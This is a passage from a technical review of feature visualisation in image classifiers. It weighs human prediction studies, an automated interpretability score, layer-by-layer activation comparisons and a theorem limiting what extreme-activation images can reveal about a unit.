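Photographs have an obvious advantage as references because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out whether an image is faithful, since a synthetic image that only helps people predict a unit's response to other synthetic images would not be faithful.

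The task also can't reward synthetic images for separating the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it, which was the main argument for making them. For example, if a unit responds to branches but its top photographs all show birds on branches, someone who studies those photographs may conclude that it detects birds. When the test then offers a photograph of another bird on a branch and one of a car, that person picks the bird, which is correct even though they have misunderstood the unit. Someone who had studied a synthetic image of bare branches would make the same choice and score no better.

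### Covering part of the photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this causal advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it lowered it least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. In the example above, someone who knew that the unit detects branches should choose the copy where the branch is still visible.

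Five groups of 50 crowd workers did the task, each with different references:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs with all but the most important patch blurred | 66% to 67% |

The synthetic images helped people predict a unit's response a little, but no more than the alternatives did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

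People scored 60% without any references because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. Always choosing the copy whose square covers less of the main object gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. People given references of any kind therefore scored only about four points higher than these simple rules.

This is evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With margins of 3 or 4 points on each figure, the difference between two groups is uncertain by about 5 points. The squares are also crude, since each covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image and could easily hide a bird's feet along with the branch. People did no better with the blurred photographs, even though these showed them the most important patch, so the task itself may have limited performance.

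Still, photographs had led by 10 to 19 points when people saw a full set of references and chose between two different photographs, and that lead disappeared here. This is consistent with much of the lead having come from overall resemblance between the references and the test images, though a harder task would also shrink the gap.

### Newer, larger and more robust networks

Researchers had developed the standard visualisation method largely on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore ran the original two-choice task on nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), and two were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the length of the search and the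 strength of the term that keeps the images varied, so that the settings wouldn't favour GoogLeNet. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses for 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time. They did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared the two, and none of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. Predictions from synthetic images tended to be worse for more accurate networks.

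One of the nine networks was an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Robust networks produce more readable synthetic images, and here those images were also more informative. People predicted significantly better from them than from the ordinary ResNet-50's, and better than from those of any other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs, most differences between networks were not statistically significant, so the robust network's units probably weren't just easier to predict in general. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than synthetic images.

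Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions. They kept the same references but used less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographic references also dropped sharply, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthetic references.

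The synthetic images helped people recognise the photographs that excite a unit most, but barely helped with photographs that excite it strongly but not maximally. This isn't very surprising, because activation maximisation produces images that excite a unit as much as possible. However, the photographs that excite a unit most are a tiny part of what a network processes, so this is probably the most damaging result for feature visualisation in these studies.

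The harder photographs may be difficult because a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and another lower down, in which case the references couldn't have prepared anyone for them. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this because the units' activations form one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. I don't think this rules it out, since a unit that responds strongly to cat faces and somewhat less strongly to car fronts could also have a smooth distribution. People could then understand the references and still find the test harder, but the references would be an incomplete explanation of the unit.

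### Matching by appearance

People can score above chance on the task without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it with two of the networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants), rather than the expected 50%. People could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out the test photograph that looked more like those.

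The size of this shortcut differs between networks, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when they are measured from the new baselines, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above. However, the shortcut doesn't explain why photographs outperform synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues also found that difference when they showed only strongly activating references.

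More evidence that the task is about resemblance comes from an attempt to automate it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity tuned to human judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a test image and a set of references. For each test image, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

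$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-).$$

The predicted probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. For example, if $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, $\Delta(q^+)=0.3$. If the figures for $q^-$ are 0.35 and 0.45, $\Delta(q^-)=-0.1$. The difference is 0.4, so $p$ is above one half. The average of $p$ over 20 such trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

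This score closely matched the human results from 2023, with a correlation of 0.98 across network averages and 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because about 30 people judged each one, which leaves some noise in the human results.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on new units. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and had 236 people do the task on these units. People's accuracy was close to the predictions, which averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring units and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones.

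Because they needed no human participants, they could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). A first comparison of sparse autoencoder features with the original units found no systematic difference. By contrast, the language model that Zhou and colleagues used to rate EnergyDPS images rated those for sparse features much clearer than those for single neurons. The two comparisons used different networks and autoencoders, and the first measured the similarity of images while the second measured their clarity.

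The program only compares how alike images look, without working out what a unit detects, and it reproduces the human scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may reach the same answers by working out what the unit detects. But a high score on this task doesn't require that understanding, and an explanation that resembles the test photographs has an advantage whether or not it identifies what the unit responds to. The program's main validation used photographs as references. An appendix extends it to feature visualisations, with the warning that other kinds of explanation may need different settings.

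The researchers' group is now trying to use the score during training to make networks easier to interpret, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page. This could work, but a network could also raise its score by learning units whose top photographs look alike, without people understanding those units any better.

### Have people tested the newer images?

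The studies from 2020 to 2023 used the 2017 visualisation method or close variants, so their results may not apply to MACO, VITAL or images from diffusion models. Only a few prediction studies have tested the newer methods.

The main evidence for MACO is still the 174-person study by Fel and colleagues. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes four groups: one saw images made by the 2017 method, two saw different versions of MACO images, and a control group saw none. The better results with MACO are good evidence that it improves on the 2017 method. But no group saw photographs as references, so the study can't show whether MACO images do better than photographs, the baseline that the older images had failed to beat.

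The evidence for VITAL has a similar gap. In the follow-up with 42 people, Görgün and colleagues told participants that the survey was about predicting how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, affect a unit's response. VITAL did better than MACO, but a comparison with the highly activating photographs from which VITAL takes its statistics would be more informative.

There seems to be no published study in which people used images from DiG-IN, DiffExplainer or EnergyDPS to predict how a unit responds to new photographs. In the closest work on learned reconstruction, a test by Gu and colleagues, a language model made the predictions. Researchers still use versions of the two-choice task with people. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants matched a group of 24 images to one of two other groups, but the groups contained existing images ranked by activation,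 not synthetic ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others that are harder to solve by elimination. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 people. On the pointing task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary classifier of about the same size.

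People can evidently learn a lot about where these features are active. The results cannot show how much the synthetic image contributed, because every explanation combined one MACO image with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Repeating the task without the MACO image would measure its contribution.

People's confidence that they understand a unit isn't reliable evidence that they do, which matters for any study that relies on their impressions. Of the six networks, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, with a score of 3.68, yet their descriptions of those features agreed least and their clicks were the least accurate. Confidence and accuracy do sometimes go together, and both were higher with photographs in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues.

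Many researchers still judge their images by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted activation maximisation to features inside Stable Diffusion, which is both the image generator and the network they want to explain. They evaluated the results by eye because, they write, there is "still no accepted metric for human interpretability". They tuned the search on 30 channels and 30 sparse autoencoder features, keeping the settings that gave better-looking images, and then applied it to other features. One setting had inconsistent effects, so they tried each feature with and without it and reported the better result. This is a sensible way to get readable images, but researchers can't use it to detect images that people misread.

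In one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's examples, the synthetic images for a feature consisted of coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, but their compositions followed the same diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature responds to diagonal composition, and that the dataset examples alone wouldn't have made this clear. A prediction test could check these conclusions without an agreed metric of interpretability. If they are right, people who have seen the strokes should be better at picking which of two new pictures activates the feature than people who have seen only the dataset examples.

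## Do these images show how the network handles natural images?

A prediction test compares what people expect a unit to do with what it does, but it doesn't examine how the network computes that response from the pixels. A synthetic image and a photograph could both produce a high "cat" score while activating quite different neurons in the earlier layers. The synthetic image would then show one way to raise the score, but not how photographs of cats raise it.

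### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a check for this. They visualised the class outputs of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They chose class outputs because we know what these units should respond to, which isn't true of hidden neurons.

In each layer, they compared the activations for three kinds of pair:

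- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.

The comparison uses Spearman correlation, which ranks a layer's neurons by activation for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. If $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair, the scaled similarity is

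$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if a visualisation of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza, and 0.21 between the visualisation and a photograph of a cat, then $s = 0.01/0.10 = 0.1$.

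Comparing every pair of ImageNet's validation photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

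The rise near the end is weak evidence that the visualisations show how the network handles natural images. GoogLeNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, so any image with a very high "cat" score has to excite neurons that count towards "cat". Feather and colleagues' metamers also matched photographs closely in late layers, yet many of them looked like noise.

Low scores in the earliest layers aren't very damaging either, because a drawing of a cat could be a good explanation even if its edges and colours differed from those in a photograph. The middle layers matter most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should contain the parts that the network finds in photographs of cats.

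Visualisations might activate the network differently from natural images just because they are unlike anything in its training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two photographic baselines with other image collections, including NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted the network's processing, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should also produce dissimilar activations. Except in the last few layers, their activations were still much more similar than those of a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph.

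Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity doesn't matter or the visualisations are even further from ImageNet than NINCO images are. The second seems likely, since NINCO images are still photographs. That would explain why the visualisations fail, but it wouldn't make them a better guide to how the network processes photographs.

Layout could explain part of the gap. The check compares neurons position by position, so a visualisation with a dozen cat's eyes scattered across it could score low even if it activates the same channels as a photograph. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but they tend to show one main object near the centre. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout matters.

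### What a pass or a failure means

A visualisation is meant to show what the network detects in ordinary images, so failing the check counts against it. If the middle layers' response to a "cat" image is no more similar to their response to photographs of cats than to their response to photographs of pizzas, the fur and eyes that people see in the image are probably not what the network detects in photographs.

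A faithful image could still lose some points. If a "zebra" output depends only on stripes, a picture of bare stripes would be faithful, but it would lack the legs, grass and sky that photographs of zebras share. But this can't easily explain a score near 0, since bare stripes should still resemble zebras more than a pizza does.

Passing is much weaker evidence. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, because the network processes it much like the photographs, but people would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The picture of a cyclist for a unit that responds to wheels would pass in the same way.

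Real photographs pass the check by definition, so it can't distinguish an informative photograph from a misleading one. This makes the check less useful for images from learned generators, because the more closely such an image resembles a photograph, the more likely it is to pass, whether or not the unit responds to what people notice in it.

### Have newer methods passed?

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check. The clearest example is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), whose method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever excites the unit:

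$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|\phi_l(\tau(x))-\phi_l(\tau(x_0))\|.$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied to both images, and $\phi_l$ gives the activations of layer $l$. The penalty keeps the network's activations for the new image close to those for the photograph. The method doesn't need a robust network or a generator.

The paper measured similarity by ordinary correlation, averaged over all layers. Conventional visualisations again scored poorly, while the accentuated images matched photographs of the class better, on average, than those photographs matched each other. Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional visualisations. With a very strong penalty, they matched photographs well in early layers but less well in later ones, so a moderate penalty worked best.

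This is the closest to a published reply to Geirhos and colleagues, and it shows that a search can produce images that the network processes much like photographs. But the good scores are partly a product of the method itself, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps one layer's activations near their original values. Averaging over layers also makes it unclear which layers the similarity comes from.

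An example in *Feature Accentuation* shows why a natural path isn't enough. In a photograph of an iguana, "school bus" was among the outputs that the image suppressed most. Optimising the photograph to raise that output still changed it substantially, and someone could easily mistake the result for evidence that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original. The paper therefore recommends using a heatmap to hide changes in regions that did not contribute to the unit's original activation.

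In a small prediction test in the same paper, people were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over dataset examples is hard to rely on.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL by comparing generated images of five dog breeds with real photographs at the last hidden layer. The activations for VITAL's images fell among those for real photographs of the same breed, but those for the Fourier method's images did not. This was to be expected, because VITAL's search matches activations to those of real photographs. The comparison also doesn't show what happens in the middle layers.

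Apparently no one has published a layer-by-layer check of images from learned generators. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 EnergyDPS samples for one feature at each of several guidance strengths. Stronger guidance towards activating the feature moved the samples further from what the diffusion model generates without guidance. This is evidence that the feature influences the images, but it doesn't show whether DINOv3 processes them as it processes photographs.

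*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) provides more recent evidence that networks can reach the same output in different ways. It makes sparse edits to a white image until its similarity to a target, as measured by an image encoder, is very high, although people see nothing like the target in it. Gradually blending the edited image into a real photograph of the target often made the similarity drop sharply before it recovered. The paper concludes that the encoder can arrive at a high similarity in two separate ways. The blending is only indirect evidence, because mixing two images could weaken the patterns in both even if the encoder processes them alike. Comparing activations layer by layer would be a more direct test.

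### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

A better search might produce images that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search couldn't guarantee that someone understands the unit. They imagine giving a person the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values, and asking them to predict the unit's activation $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

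Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, for units in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every prediction rule, there is another unit $f'$ with the same two extreme images and values for which the prediction $D(x)$ satisfies

$$\max_x |f'(x)-D(x)| \ge \tfrac12\,(f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}).$$

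A simplified version of the functions in their proof shows why. Let $x$ be the fraction of a wheel that is visible in a picture, with everything else fixed, and consider two units:

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

| Fraction of the wheel visible | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have an activation of 0 when there is no wheel and 1 when the whole wheel is visible, so the same two pictures could represent either of them. But when half the wheel is visible, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ at its maximum. Someone who predicts an activation of $p$ is wrong by $p$ for one unit and $1-p$ for the other, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. They can't even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. (Each unit also reaches one of its extremes at other values of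 $x$, but tilting the flat parts slightly would remove these ties without changing the argument much.)

### Which units escape the theorem?

Geirhos and colleagues found that knowing more about the unit can help only if the knowledge is very specific. In this table, "no" means the two extreme images can't guarantee a correct answer.

| What the person knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation accurately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
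|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| Its activation only ever rises, or only ever falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
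| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for linear units with several inputs is surprising, because activation maximisation recovers a linear unit's weights in the first section. The results differ because Geirhos and colleagues limit the search differently, restricting each pixel separately to values between 0 and 1. With two pixels, the units $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ then both have their lowest activation at $(0,1)$ and their highest at $(1,0)$. On the image $(1,1)$, however, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

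If the search instead fixes the image's overall size, $\|x\|=\rho$, the image that maximises the activation gives the direction of the weights $w$. The maximum and minimum activations, $b\pm\rho\|w\|$, then give the size of the weights, $\|w\|$, and the constant $b$. Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the pixel limits or adding regularisation could help in this way for linear units.

Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change would also help if the limit were strict enough. In the wheel example, both units rise by up to 2 per unit of $x$. If the person knew that the rate never exceeded 1, only a straight line could join the two extremes, so they could predict every activation exactly.

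Adversarially robust networks react less to small changes, but the limit would have to be very strict for images. If the two extreme images differ by the full range in at least one pixel value, the theorem still applies unless changing every pixel value by 0.1 is certain to move the activation by less than 20% of its range. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarial training covered changes of only about 0.008 per pixel value when spread evenly, and only around the training photographs.

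### How much does this matter for trained networks?

The theorem guarantees that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. It is therefore consistent with the studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and others, in which people predicted responses from synthetic images better than chance. The participants' expectations may suit the units that training on photographs tends to produce.

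Even the result for trained networks is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs. The proof covers trained networks by using training data made up to suit each function, with inputs spread evenly over all possible values, so nearly all the training images would look like noise. Training on photographs might produce a much narrower range of units, for which the extreme images are a better guide.

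The theorem is also about a prediction's error on the single worst image, which need not look like a photograph. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They don't say how likely ordinary training is to produce such functions, and think finding out would require solving major problems in learning theory.

The theorem gives no reason to trust photographs more than synthetic images. Two units could have the same ten top photographs and still respond differently to others, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to dataset examples. The theorem therefore can't explain why people predict a unit's responses better from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may be because networks process synthetic images differently from photographs.

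Geirhos and colleagues tested one idea suggested by the theorem, that units which behave more simply should be easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started gradient ascent from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start were easier for people to predict from visualisations in the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). The relationship weakened when all 512 steps were included, and how far the search strayed from a straight line had no relationship with accuracy (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the result preliminary, and the correlation is less convincing because it depends on which steps are counted.

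### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory but not confirmatory use. Their *Don't trust your eyes* conference presentation equates exploration with generating hypotheses. A researcher uses an image to guess what a unit might respond to, and a wrong guess wastes only the time spent testing it. Confirmatory use means treating the image as proof, for example that a classifier ignores people's skin colour because no skin appears in its visualisations.

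The arms in the "dumbbell" images are a good example of exploration, because they suggest that the classifier relies on arms. Comparing its scores for photographs of dumbbells with and without an arm could confirm this. Augustin and colleagues took this further step for CLIP's mistake about wooden spoons, which they confirmed with real photographs.

Using visualisations as confirmation is especially risky when the person checking a network doesn't control it. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can alter it to change its visualisations with little effect on its accuracy. They conclude that outside auditors, such as regulators, can't rely on visualisations.

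They also advise people to look at dataset examples alongside every visualisation, as Olah and colleagues had already recommended. Disagreement between the two is a useful warning, but both can support the same wrong interpretation, because a unit's top photographs can share the misleading background of its synthetic image. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work showing that people can manipulate dataset examples too.
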